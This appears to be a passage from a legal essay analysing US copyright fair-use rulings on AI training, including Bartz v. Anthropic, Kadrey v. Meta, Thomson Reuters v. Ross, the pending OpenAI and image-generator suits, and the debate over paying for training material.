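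The example helps Meta less than it seems to, because the researcher has little choice of source and Meta had plenty, as Chhabria acknowledged. Still, his approach is closer to that of the courts that ruled on Google's book scanning, which considered the copies together with the search engine they were made for. The judges also disagreed partly because the facts differed. Anthropic kept pirated books for general use, while the authors suing Meta had no evidence that it downloaded any for a purpose other than training. On Meta's facts, Alsup would have had to decide whether to apply the stricter rule he had only suggested.

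Chhabria thought the way Meta got the books could matter if its downloads had helped the pirate sites, for example through advertising income, but the authors had offered no evidence of that. He postponed ruling on their claim that Meta had also passed parts of the books on to other users of the file-sharing network.

The second factor favoured the authors. Meta said it had used only the functional elements of their books, and Chhabria replied that word order, word choice and grammar are how writers express themselves. On the third factor, he accepted that a model learns more from a whole book than from half of one. Meta had also trained Llama not to repeat its sources, and neither side's expert could get it to reproduce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the books.

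| | Training (*Bartz*) | Scanning bought books (*Bartz*) | Pirated library (*Bartz*) | Downloading and training (*Kadrey*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First factor | Anthropic | Anthropic | Authors | Meta |
| Second factor | Authors | Authors, slightly | Authors | Authors |
| Third factor | Anthropic | Anthropic | Authors | Meta |
| Fourth factor | Anthropic | Neutral | Authors | Meta, for lack of evidence |
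| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use | Fair use |

Like Alsup, Chhabria rejected the claim for lost training licences, which took up most of the authors' argument on the fourth factor. None of the thirteen authors had ever sold a training licence or been offered one. Chhabria called the claim circular, for the same reason Sack had given in *Blanch*. Lynch had counted Goldsmith's lost reference fee in 2021, but he had already found that Warhol's use was not transformative.

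### Schoolchildren and market dilution

The judges disagreed most sharply over books that a model writes without copying anyone. The authors suing Anthropic argued that training would lead to an explosion of works competing with theirs. Alsup assumed this was true, but thought the complaint was no different from objecting that "training schoolchildren to write well" would produce more competitors. He reasoned that people have always read books, remembered them and drawn on them in their own writing, and that it would be "unthinkable" to charge them each time. In his view, copyright protects authors' works but does not protect authors from competition.

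Chhabria replied two days later that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" building a product with which one person could generate countless books. He called the resulting harm to authors market dilution. In his example, a model trained on biographies might produce endless biographies. Readers would still want Robert Caro's life of Lyndon Johnson, but lesser-known books about Johnson would probably lose sales. AI-written novels would not hurt Agatha Christie's sales much, but they might stop the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. He expected news articles, gardening books and typical romance novels to suffer more than memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them.

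Meta objected that the fourth factor covers harm only from output that infringes. Souter had written in *Campbell* that the only relevant harm is market substitution, and Chhabria answered that a reader who buys an AI-written romance instead of a human one has substituted one for the other. The same is true of a reader who buys a rival human author's romance, and copyright has never protected novelists from that. His better argument was that the AI model owes part of its ability to unlicensed copies of the books it competes with, and can produce millions of competing works. He admitted that no court had decided a case on market dilution, but thought the law should take account of a technology that could cause it on this scale.

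Alsup's comparison works well for the style and technique that a model picks up, since nobody owns those, but less well for the copying. A child who learns from a novel normally reads a copy that someone has paid for and makes no new ones, whereas Anthropic made so many copies in training that it said counting them would be impractical. Alsup recognised part of this when he said that readers may have to pay to get a book in the first place, which is why the company lost on the pirated files.

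Chhabria believed that market dilution would often win the case for authors, and that training without permission would be illegal "in most cases". But the thirteen authors had not mentioned dilution in their complaint or in their own motion. At the hearing he repeatedly asked whether AI-generated work could flood the market, according to Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025). The authors could offer only a short passage in an expert's report about AI-written books on Amazon. Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on their sales in the period after it released Llama 3. Chhabria wanted to know:

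- whether Llama could write such books, or soon would;
- whether they would compete with these authors' books in particular;
- how many sales the authors would lose;
- how much worse off they would be than if developers had trained only on books they were free to use.

The last question is the hardest because a model trained on books that are out of copyright could also write romances, so authors have to show how much better the copyrighted books make it. No single novel makes much difference to a model, as Meta argued. But the fourth factor also covers what would happen if everyone copied the same way, so authors can rely on the combined effect of all the books.

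Evidence of dilution would not have helped the authors in Alsup's court, because he had already assumed that harm and decided it did not count. He said they would need a different case, with proof that Claude gave users infringing copies. In Chhabria's court, good evidence of dilution would at least have led to a trial. But his order affected only the thirteen people who had sued, and his predictions about other authors were not necessary to the result. Neither judge's ruling binds other courts.

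### The Anthropic settlement

After Alsup's ruling, the main question left for trial was what Anthropic owed for the pirated library. In July 2025 he allowed the three authors to represent other copyright owners, but only on the piracy claims over LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror, according to AI Law Wiki's *Bartz v Anthropic PBC*. Owners qualified only if they had registered their books in time, which Goldsmith had not done with her photograph.

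The trial was due to start on 1 December. The final list had 482,460 works. At the ordinary minimum of $750 each, Anthropic would have owed about $362 million, and at the $150,000 maximum for wilful infringement, about $72 billion. Alsup had said that buying a copy of a book later did not excuse stealing it, though it might affect the damages. In August Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. As the Authors Guild reported in *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), she said that the payment of about $3,000 per work was four times the statutory minimum. When some authors objected that it was far below the maximum, she replied that they could have lost at trial and that courts might have reduced a verdict of many billions. She awarded the lawyers about $102 million instead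 of the $187.5 million they had requested.

Owners had claimed 440,490 of the works, or 91.3%, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). That is an unusually high rate for a class action. Anthropic gets nothing back for works that nobody claims. It is paying in four instalments, the last due in September 2027 (Silicon Canals, 2026). The author and publisher of each book generally share the money.

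Anthropic is paying authors for how it obtained their books. Alsup had already ruled that training was fair use, so the authors had little to bargain with on that point. *Historic Anthropic Copyright Settlement Receives Final Approval*, from their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser, describes the claims as being about "unlawfully acquiring books". Payment depends on whether a book is on the settlement list, so an author gets about the same as everyone else for a listed book that sat unused in the pirated library, and nothing for an unlisted book that Anthropic bought second-hand, scanned and used for training. The $3,000 is therefore poor evidence of what a training licence is worth.

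AP (2026) reported that Anthropic had used the pirated copies to train Claude. Anthropic said in the settlement that no part of either pirate collection was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. Alsup wrote that the company had used portions of both collections to train models, but he did not say that it had released those models, so his order may be consistent with Anthropic's statement.

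Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files and the copies made from them, unless the law requires it to keep them. In return, owners gave up their claims over its acquisition and copying of the listed books up to 25 August 2025. They can still sue over Claude's output and over anything Anthropic does after that date. Owners of books that are not on the list gave up no claims.

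## The Ross appeal and the pending AI cases, 2026

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, became the first US appeals court to rule on AI training. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that closed in 2021, had used material from Westlaw to train a legal search engine that it hoped would replace Westlaw. The court held that this was not fair use, and its reasoning on the first factor closely follows Sotomayor's opinion in Warhol. The case is older and smaller than the authors' suits against Anthropic and Meta.

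### How Ross trained its search engine

Lawyers use Westlaw to find court decisions. Nobody owns the decisions, but editors at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, write headnotes that briefly state the points of law in each one. A headnote appears above the decision and links to the passage it summarises. According to Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, the editors are instructed to keep each note to 800 characters where possible and generally follow the court's language, but the note must make sense to someone who has not read the decision.

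Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross after entering an IBM competition. They wanted a lawyer to be able to type a question in ordinary English and get back relevant passages from about ten million court decisions. To teach the program what a good answer looked like, Ross hired a company called LegalEase, and the work went as follows:

1. LegalEase and a subcontractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from decisions.
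2. The writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions.
3. They graded each passage as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.
4. Ross turned the memos into a format its program could read, and the program learned from them which passages answer which questions.

So Ross often got the benefit of both the editor's wording and the editor's judgement about which passage it matched. Thomson Reuters had refused to license its content to Ross before LegalEase did this work, as the law firm Stevens & Lee explains in *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use*. Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped it would be a substitute, and some law firms switched. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross shut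 down its service the next year, blaming the cost of the lawsuit.

### Bibas changes his mind

Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge temporarily sitting as the trial judge, ruled in 2023 that a jury should decide whether the copying was fair use. Shortly before the trial, he postponed it and invited both sides to argue fair use again. On 11 February 2025 he reversed himself, ruling for Thomson Reuters on 2,243 headnotes and rejecting the fair use defence (Bibas 2025).

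Ross's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes whose wording closely resembled the memo questions but differed significantly from the court decisions. Bibas compared the texts himself and concluded that no reasonable juror could deny the copying of 2,243 of those headnotes. He also held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, and compared an editor choosing which words of a decision to keep with a sculptor cutting away marble.

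Ross's best argument was that its customers never saw the headnotes, which it had copied only at an intermediate stage. The program answered every question with text from public court decisions. Ross relied on software cases in which courts had allowed this kind of copying. In one, a company copied the code in Sega's game cartridges to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. According to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), Bibas treated Ross differently because those cases concerned functional code and because the copying in them had been necessary to innovate, while Ross had not needed Westlaw's headnotes.

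Bibas structured his analysis of the first factor on the 2023 decision. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*, he weighed Ross's commercial purpose against how far its use differed from Westlaw's, and found no "further purpose or different character". Ross had used the headnotes to build a competing research tool. He thought the second and third factors favoured Ross, the third because Ross had never shown the headnotes to the public.

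He gave the most weight to the fourth factor, finding harm to the market for legal research and to a potential market for AI training data. As the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) noted, he thought it did not matter whether Thomson Reuters had ever used the headnotes to train its own tools, because the effect on a potential market "is enough". This standard is very generous to owners, because almost any collection of text could be training data, and on this reasoning nearly every developer would have harmed a potential market.

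Bibas noted that Ross's program, the only AI before him, was not generative. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, found the distinction unclear. He criticised Bibas for not addressing comparable precedents, such as those on plagiarism detection software and on digitising libraries for text analysis. Those tools copy whole works but give users none of the authors' expression, and courts had held that they were fair use. Ross's program did not give users Westlaw's expression either, so Sag's objection deserved an answer, which is probably that neither a plagiarism checker nor a library index competes with the works it copies.

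### The argument on appeal

Both sides wanted the appeals court to rule before any trial, and Bibas sent it two questions, whether the headnotes were original and whether the copying was fair use. In the *Thomson Reuters v ROSS Innovators Amici Brief* (2025), a group of legal technology companies supporting Ross argued that individual headnotes were not original and that the use was transformative. They also argued that if it mattered for the third factor that the public never saw the headnotes, as Bibas had ruled, it should also have mattered for the first.

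Thomson Reuters (2025) argued in its brief that Ross had harmed Westlaw itself, the market for training material, and the licensing of Westlaw content. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity, whose brief several writers' groups joined, based its argument on the Warhol decision and added market dilution to the harms. Dilution fits this case poorly because Ross's program produced no writing that could flood a market.

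In April 2026 the Third Circuit gave Ross a new precedent. Many building codes require builders to follow technical standards written by ASTM, a private standards body. UpCodes, a website for builders, had published some of those standards in full. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), the court held that UpCodes would probably succeed with its fair use defence. The first three fair use factors strongly favoured UpCodes, and there was too little evidence about market harm to tell which side the fourth favoured. Ross hoped to benefit because it too was helping people find the law.

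The comparison with UpCodes failed because the two companies copied different kinds of material. UpCodes published standards that legislators had made part of the law, so nobody could read the law without them. A lawyer can read a court decision without the headnote, and Ross already had ten million decisions. *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, by the law firm Sterne Kessler, also reports that Ross conceded at the 11 June hearing that its product and Westlaw were "at some level" the same to a user.

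Ross's admission that it was a commercial competitor weakened its fair use defence after the 2023 Warhol ruling. Dale Cendali, the lawyer for Thomson Reuters, told the judges to look at the purpose of the copying, not the technology. She argued that the admission fitted Sotomayor's phrase "same or highly similar" purposes, according to MLex's *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*. Ross later cited a Justice Department statement on AI, and Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support the defence, as Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reported.

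### The model in the middle

Montgomery-Reeves, writing for three judges, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that the headnotes had the small amount of creativity that copyright requires, and that Ross had used them "for a highly similar purpose" to Westlaw's, hoping to compete directly with it.

According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the judge accepted that using headnotes to write training questions was "arguably" a little different from showing them to lawyers, but she compared the two companies' ultimate purposes. Westlaw publishes headnotes to help researchers find relevant law, and Ross copied them to build a platform that does the same. She therefore found the use "minimally transformative, at best".

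Montgomery-Reeves used the same method as Sotomayor, who had compared the magazine cover with the normal use of a celebrity portrait. Montgomery-Reeves compared the finished search engine with the normal use of a headnote. In both cases the purposes were close and the use was commercial, so the copier needed some other justification.

Ross had no justification for copying that satisfied the judges. According to the evidence, the headnotes gave the memo writers "an easy way" to frame questions, but they could have written the questions directly from the decisions. Montgomery-Reeves wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." Sotomayor had made nearly the same distinction between necessary and merely helpful copying. The refusal of a licence does little to help Ross, because it could have reached its goal without the owner's work, unlike 2 Live Crew.

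Montgomery-Reeves distinguished the precedent on Google's book scanning in a similar way. Google's search tool served a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books, whereas Ross did not send anyone to Westlaw. She distinguished the software cases, including *Google v. Oracle*, because the companies in them had copied what they needed to reach functional elements and make programs work together.

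The weak point is again that the result can depend on how specifically a judge describes a purpose. Ross could say that the purposes differ a good deal, because lawyers read headnotes to learn what a case decided, while Ross used training questions to make a program recognise relevant passages. Montgomery-Reeves instead described the purposes by their end result, as Chhabria had done for Meta's downloads, but in Ross's case that counted against the developer. Her choice is easy to defend here because Ross wanted Westlaw's own customers. It would be much harder to apply to a model that people use for hundreds of unrelated tasks.

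### The other factors, and a market for training data

The two courts agreed on the result but not on every factor.

| Factor | Bibas, 2025 | Third Circuit, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose and character | Thomson Reuters | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the headnotes | Ross | Ross, slightly |
| Amount copied | Ross | Thomson Reuters |
| Market effect | Thomson Reuters | Thomson Reuters |

On the second factor, the appeals court accepted that the headnotes were published and largely factual. On the third, Ross argued that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. (The 2,243 headnotes are about 0.008%, so the figure presumably covers a larger group that Thomson Reuters had accused Ross of copying.) Montgomery-Reeves did not think the percentage mattered. She treated each headnote as a complete work and concluded that Ross had taken more than it needed, because it could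 have used the court decisions instead.

The change on the third factor affects AI developers more than the small amounts at issue suggest. Bibas considered how much of the copied text reached the public, a test that nearly every developer with good output filters would pass. The appeals court instead judges the amount copied against what the developer's purpose requires, so a developer who loses on the first factor will probably also lose on the third.

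On the fourth factor, Ross was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market, which would have been enough for Thomson Reuters to win. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) quotes the court as also finding that "the market for licensing headnotes as text to train AI is rapidly developing". Thomson Reuters already used its headnotes to train its own products, including an AI search function called WestSearch Plus. The judges reasoned that the lack of licences to other companies did not prove there was no market.

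This is more careful than Bibas's remark about a potential market, because it requires some evidence of real activity. That evidence is still thin. A company that trains its own software on its own text shows that the text is valuable for training, but not that it sells licences, and Thomson Reuters had refused to sell one to Ross. In 2006 Sack had asked whether the owner would in general develop or license the kind of use in dispute. It is hard to argue that Thomson Reuters would in general license its headnotes to rivals.

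Mills reads the ruling too broadly in summarising it as holding that training is not fair use where a licensing market exists or is emerging. The court found a substitute product, a nearly identical purpose and no need to copy, and the training market was one more point under one factor. A developer whose model does not compete with the works it copied would still have a strong argument that counting lost licence fees as harm is circular. Alsup and Chhabria had both rejected claims for lost training licences on roughly that ground, after finding training highly transformative.

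### Why it mattered that Ross's program wrote nothing

Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's AI was "not a generative AI", because it created no new expression and only returned passages from existing decisions. This limits the ruling, so a later court can say that the Third Circuit has not decided whether training a chatbot is fair use. Bibas had also left that question open.

The distinction also bears on the first fair use factor. A chatbot developer can point to new text, code or advice as the further purpose of its copying, which Ross could not do. But new expression alone was not enough for the Warhol Foundation, so a developer still has to explain why the output serves a different purpose from the works used in training.

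Non-generative tools also have the advantage that they cannot produce imitations of the works they copied. Ross lost even though its tool posed no such danger. This is presumably why Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, a post for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, sees the ruling as a bad sign for chatbot makers. That conclusion is reasonable where a chatbot sells the same thing as its sources, such as a summary of this morning's news, but it does not follow for a chatbot that helps someone fix a spreadsheet.

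Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the ruling mainly over merger. Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not protect a sentence when there are only a few ways to express its idea, because owning the sentence would then amount to owning the idea. A headnote has to state a rule of law accurately in a few hundred characters, usually in words close to the court's own, so the argument is serious. The court answered it partly by leaving open whether a headnote that copies a decision word for word can be copyrighted. None of the 2,243 headnotes did that. If the merger argument had succeeded, Ross would have owed nothing and the court would not have needed to reach fair use.

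The courts have not decided what Ross owes. For statutory damages, Congress counted all the parts of a compilation as one work, so Thomson Reuters may be entitled to only one award for the Westlaw material rather than 2,243. Ross is no longer in business, so a large award would be hard to collect. Unless it asked for a rehearing or an extension, Ross had until 28 December to take the case to the Supreme Court. The ruling binds only trial courts in the Third Circuit, but lawyers expected other courts to consider its reasoning almost at once, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

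### The suits against OpenAI and Microsoft

The most important of those other courts is the one in Manhattan, where the Authors Guild and novelists including George R.R. Martin and John Grisham sued OpenAI in September 2023 over books it had copied to train its GPT models. That December, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, its investor and partner, alleging that they had trained on millions of its articles and that the models could reproduce some of them word for word. In 2025 a judicial panel combined these suits with others from around the country before Judge Sidney Stein, who in 2023 had declined to rule before trial that Richard Prince's Instagram portraits were fair use.

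In October 2025 Stein allowed the authors to pursue a claim that ChatGPT's answers infringed their books, because a jury could find some of its detailed plot summaries and proposed sequels too similar to the originals. He did not decide fair use. In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft asked him to rule in their favour on fair use without a trial, and the suits were still pending in November.

The Copyright Alliance filed a brief for the plaintiffs after the Ross ruling. It cites Sotomayor's opinion on nearly every major point:

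- training does not serve a transformative purpose, and a finding that it did would not settle fair use;
- markets for training licences exist, so losing those fees is a harm the court can count;
- the 2023 decision significantly undermined the older rulings on which the defendants rely;
- knowingly using pirated copies should weigh heavily against fair use.

Those older rulings include the Google Books case, decisions on image search engines, the software cases and *Google v. Oracle*. According to the Alliance, the defendants argue that fair use applies to training "for all the same reasons" as it did there. The Alliance replies that a court has to judge each case on its facts. It also cites law professor Jiarui Liu's study of rulings up to 2017, which found that copiers won 94% of the time when courts accepted their use as transformative. Sotomayor's opinion ended that near-automatic link,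 so the Alliance is right that a defendant can no longer win simply by calling its use transformative.

But the claim that Sotomayor undermined the Google Books ruling is weak, because she cited Leval's opinion in that case with approval when she explained that a distinct purpose can justify copying. She also argued that *Google v. Oracle* fitted her test. The 2023 decision did undermine the argument that a new meaning or look is enough to justify copying, but OpenAI does not need that argument. It can argue that people read a novel for the story, whereas OpenAI used the novel to teach a program how language works. Judge Alsup accepted a similar argument from Anthropic. The Tenth Circuit's *Tiger King* ruling also helps OpenAI, because the court held that a clearly distinct purpose normally needs no further justification.

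OpenAI also argues that its products do not replace those of news organisations. This argument is more convincing for old articles in a training set than for a chatbot that answers a question about today's news, possibly by fetching the article. Sotomayor's rule of judging each use separately would let Stein hold that training was fair and send the copied answers to a jury. The Times probably has a stronger case over answers than the novelists do, because people ask chatbots for news and seldom ask them for a whole novel. But the Times does not own the facts it reports, and a summary in new words may copy nothing that copyright protects.

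Stein must follow Second Circuit precedents that did not bind the California judges, and each side can cite one. In 2015 Leval allowed Google to show short snippets of books, but he stressed that the limits on them kept the search tool from becoming a substitute for the books. Three years later, in *Fox News v. TVEyes*, the court ruled against a service that recorded television broadcasts and let paying customers search them and watch clips of up to ten minutes. It accepted that the search was somewhat transformative, but found that the service had taken money from Fox by giving viewers most of what they wanted without a licence. The more copied text OpenAI's models output, the more its case resembles TVEyes rather than Google.

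Lynch's findings about Goldsmith's lost licence fees are also still good law in New York, and the plaintiffs will say that licensing text for training is now a "traditional or reasonable" market of the kind he protected. OpenAI can answer that Lynch had already found that the two pictures had similar purposes, and that Sack's circularity objection in *Blanch* still applies when a use has a truly different purpose. So the dispute about training licences depends largely on the dispute about purpose.

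Some plaintiffs elsewhere are trying to avoid fair use. On 19 October 2026 a group of Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic, alleging that it had scraped their sites against their terms and bypassed the technical measures protecting them. Mills notes that the second claim concerns how the company obtained the articles. If judges find that the measures count as protection under the law, a good reason for training may not be a defence.

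### The image generators

An image generator learns from captioned pictures. Developers add random noise to huge numbers of pictures and train the model to remove it, until the model can turn pure noise into a new image that fits a written request. A customer who would once have paid a photographer or an illustrator can type a sentence instead. This is the closest AI has come to Goldsmith's situation. The suits over image generators went to federal courts in California, where Ninth Circuit law applies.

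In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, filed in January 2023, the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists sued the makers of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the first complaint but in August 2024 allowed the main copyright claims to go ahead, including the claim that the model itself contains compressed copies of the artists' works. He did not rule on fair use, and his schedule put the trial in 2027.

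Getty Images accuses Stability AI of copying more than 12 million of its photographs, with their captions. Some of the generator's pictures carried a distorted version of Getty's watermark. Getty sued in Delaware in 2023, spent two years arguing over jurisdiction, and moved the case to San Francisco in August 2025. That November it lost the main part of a parallel case in London, where the judge held that the model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the photographs. Her ruling applied an English statute and does not bind Orrick or any other US judge, though Stability will no doubt cite her description of the technology.

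Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in Los Angeles in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. The studios put their pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and Shrek beside images that Midjourney had produced on request. They said Midjourney earned $300 million in 2024. Midjourney answered that training was fair use and that its users are responsible for what they ask for.

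The Copyright Alliance's autumn brief relies on no fair use ruling from any of these cases, so apparently there had not been one. Each plaintiff would have to focus on something different to defeat the fair use defence under Sotomayor's test.

| Suit | Strongest evidence | Hardest point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artists v. Stability AI, Midjourney and others | Their works in the training data, and customers who can request pictures in their manner | Copyright does not protect a style |
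| Getty v. Stability AI | A large existing business in licensing pictures, and the distorted watermarks | Linking the generator to fees that Getty lost |
| Studios v. Midjourney | Outputs that show recognisable characters | Holding the company responsible for users' requests |

The studios have the easiest argument on the purpose of the use. They sell pictures of their characters on posters, clothes and toys, and a subscriber who asks for Shrek gets a picture of Shrek to look at or print. Changing the setting or the colours does not help Midjourney, just as the orange background did not help the foundation. Some subscribers may be making parodies, which a court would have to judge separately, but that does not help Midjourney much with the other uses. Midjourney's point about its users resembles Karol's objection that granting a licence is not a use. But Midjourney's own servers make the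 picture, so there is a stronger reason to call it the user than there was to call the foundation one for granting a licence.

Getty can make the best argument from the 2023 case. Magazines and advertisers buy its photographs as illustrations, and they can use generated pictures for the same purpose. Under the Third Circuit's approach, a judge would ask what the finished generator is for, and both Getty and Stability supply pictures to people who need illustrations. Stability would answer that its model also designs logos and draws imaginary creatures, and that it needed billions of pictures but not Getty's in particular. Getty would reply that Ross did not need Westlaw's headnotes either. Courts will need evidence on whether a large, varied training set is necessary or merely convenient. The Copyright Office thought it might be necessary for the largest models.

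The individual artists have the hardest case, although their position looks most like Goldsmith's. Her complaint depended on a visible copy, but a generated picture usually doesn't reproduce any artist's composition. An artist may therefore have to base the claim on the copying during training and show that its purpose was close to that of the art. An illustrator has good evidence of this if she can prove that clients now type her name into the generator instead of hiring her. Her evidence of market harm is weaker, because a judge who follows Alsup would call the lost work ordinary competition. A judge who follows Chhabria would call it dilution and want figures.

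The Ninth Circuit is rehearing Sedlik's tattoo case and may also change the rules on similarity while these cases are pending. If the larger panel makes it harder for copiers to win by arguing that the works aren't similar, artists who can get a close copy of their work from an AI generator will benefit too.

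## The argument over paying for training material

No court has yet decided how much an AI company must pay for training on copyrighted work. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion over pirated copies, not over training itself, and no judge has decided what Ross owes Thomson Reuters. But copyright owners have connected the Warhol decision with AI since the day the Supreme Court announced it. The New Republic reported that David Israelite, president of the National Music Publishers' Association, welcomed it as a help to songwriters "in the artificial intelligence era".

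Copyright law imposes no separate duty to pay for training material, so the argument over payment is mostly about whether training is fair use. Congress could, however, require payment without letting copyright owners refuse permission.

### The case for payment

The best argument that owners can build on Sotomayor's opinion has four premises:

1. Developers copy whole works to make a commercial product.
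2. The product serves much the same purpose as the works.
3. The developers are not commenting on the works and have no other need for these particular ones.
4. Owners sell licences for this kind of copying, so a developer who copies without one deprives them of income.

If the first three are true, the first factor weighs against the developer, as it did against the foundation. If owners do sell such licences, the fourth factor also favours them.

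Commercial copying is the easiest premise to establish, but it has counted for little by itself since *Campbell*. Nearly everything depends on whether the copy serves the same purpose as the original. *Position*, a 2026 paper by the engineers Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues, argues that generative models are "fundamentally designed to satisfy the exact same market demand" as the works they learn from, and concludes that the first factor counts "definitively" against developers. Sotomayor did not go that far, since she treated transformation as a matter of degree. The argument is also too general, because it fits a generator of stock illustrations much better than a program that corrects spreadsheets.

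Their main argument is that if copying a picture for training was unlawful, a filter added later to stop the model from reproducing its sources cannot make the copying lawful. They compare this to a thief who returns stolen goods but has still stolen them. If they are right, a developer would owe a fee even if no user ever sees the picture. But the argument assumes that the copying was unlawful. The Copyright Office thought that good filters help a developer show that copying whole works was reasonable, and a court that agreed would consider the filters before deciding whether the copying infringed copyright.

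Copyright owners have a strong argument about targeting. An image generator doesn't comment on the photographs in its training set, and its developer usually cannot explain why it needed any particular one. The foundation lost because it lacked that explanation for using Goldsmith's photograph, but a developer needs a compelling explanation only if its use has the same purpose as the photographs.

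### The case against payment

Developers can start by pointing out that the Court's 2023 decision was narrow. It considered one licence of one picture, which Goldsmith's lawyers could lay over her photograph to show the match. Sotomayor gave no opinion on whether Warhol had been entitled to copy the photograph in his studio. A developer can compare training to that studio copying and argue that the decision applies only when someone sells a recognisable copy at the end. The comparison is imperfect because Warhol's studio work was for a magazine that had a licence.

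The main argument for developers is older than the decision. Matthew Sag in 2018, and Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey in 2021, argued that copying a work to extract patterns, rather than to pass on its expression, supports fair use. Utsunomiya and colleagues disagree but acknowledge that legal scholars generally take this view of training. The argument is that nobody owns the fact that faces have two eyes, or the habit of lighting singers from one side, and a program can learn such things only by copying pictures that show them. If the public then receives only these general lessons, the photographer has lost nothing that copyright protects.

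Most AI outputs do not copy any one picture, so a photographer who loses work to them loses it to lawful competition. Judge Alsup held something similar about books. The Copyright Office's point that developers choose professional photographs for their looks is a good reply when it concerns the combined lighting and composition of one picture, but a poor one when it concerns a general style, which anybody may imitate. The competition argument also fails for pictures that a model has memorised and can reproduce.

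Both sides rely on comparisons. Developers compare AI training to a student's learning, while Utsunomiya and colleagues compare it to theft. In *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) warn courts against metaphors that make these problems look easy. They divide the making of AI content into eight stages, from the original works through datasets and training to the output. They decline to give one answer for all eight, because companies make choices with legal consequences at every stage.

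### One photograph, two purposes

Suppose a photographer takes a studio portrait of a singer and a magazine prints it with a profile. A developer collects the portrait and its caption from the magazine's website and uses them, with billions of other images, to train an image generator. The developer's purpose can be accurately described in two ways.

| | Described by what training does | Described by what the product is for |
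| --- | --- | --- |
| The photograph | Shows readers the singer | Supplies a picture to someone who needs an illustration |
| The copying | Teaches a program how words relate to shapes and colours | Helps to supply pictures to people who need illustrations |
| Are the purposes close? | No | Yes |
| Does the developer need a separate reason for using this picture? | Normally not | Yes, and it has none |
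| Likely winner of the first factor | Developer | Photographer |

The developer copied the same portrait in both columns. Under the stages that Lee and colleagues set out, the left-hand column stops at training and the right-hand one continues to the service that customers use. Judge Alsup's analysis stopped at training. The Third Circuit and Judge Chhabria both considered the finished product, but Ross lost the first fair use factor and Meta won it. So a court can consider the finished product and still find for the developer if it describes that product broadly enough.

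How customers use the product is more useful evidence than the mechanics of training, because no company spends millions of dollars adjusting weights for its own sake. If most customers use a generator for jobs they would have given to photographers or picture agencies, the right-hand column is closer to the truth. If only a few do, a judge who adopted that column's description would be treating the least favourable use as the whole.

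Licensing could also change how courts define the purposes of a photograph. Sotomayor inferred the purposes of Goldsmith's photograph partly from the licences that photographers sell. If agencies regularly sell photographs as training material, a photographer can argue that training is now one of the ordinary purposes of a photograph. The original and the AI developer's use would then share a purpose, even if a judge described it narrowly. But agencies can sell such permission mainly because developers fear that they need it, so the circularity objection applies here too.

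### The circularity objection and Texaco

Copyright owners usually count a lost training fee as market harm, and developers reply with the circularity objection that helped Koons against Blanch. The Second Circuit gave its main answer to that objection in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a case about photocopies.

Texaco, the oil company, employed 400 to 500 research scientists. Its library subscribed to scientific journals and passed them around, and the scientists photocopied articles to keep. The American Geophysical Union and 82 other publishers sued, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center. To save time, the two sides agreed to argue about eight items from the *Journal of Catalysis* that one scientist had copied for his files. Publishers had already set up the Copyright Clearance Center in 1977 to sell permission to copy. It charged companies either for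 each copy or, from 1983, a yearly blanket fee.

Leval, then a trial judge, ruled for the publishers in 1992, and the appeals court agreed. Judge Jon Newman accepted that courts cannot count every fee an owner might like to charge, so he counted only fees lost in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". The Clearance Center had created such a market for photocopying. He added that counting lost fees is circular "only if the availability of payment is conclusive against fair use". A lost fee is only one consideration among several, so a copier can still win without paying.

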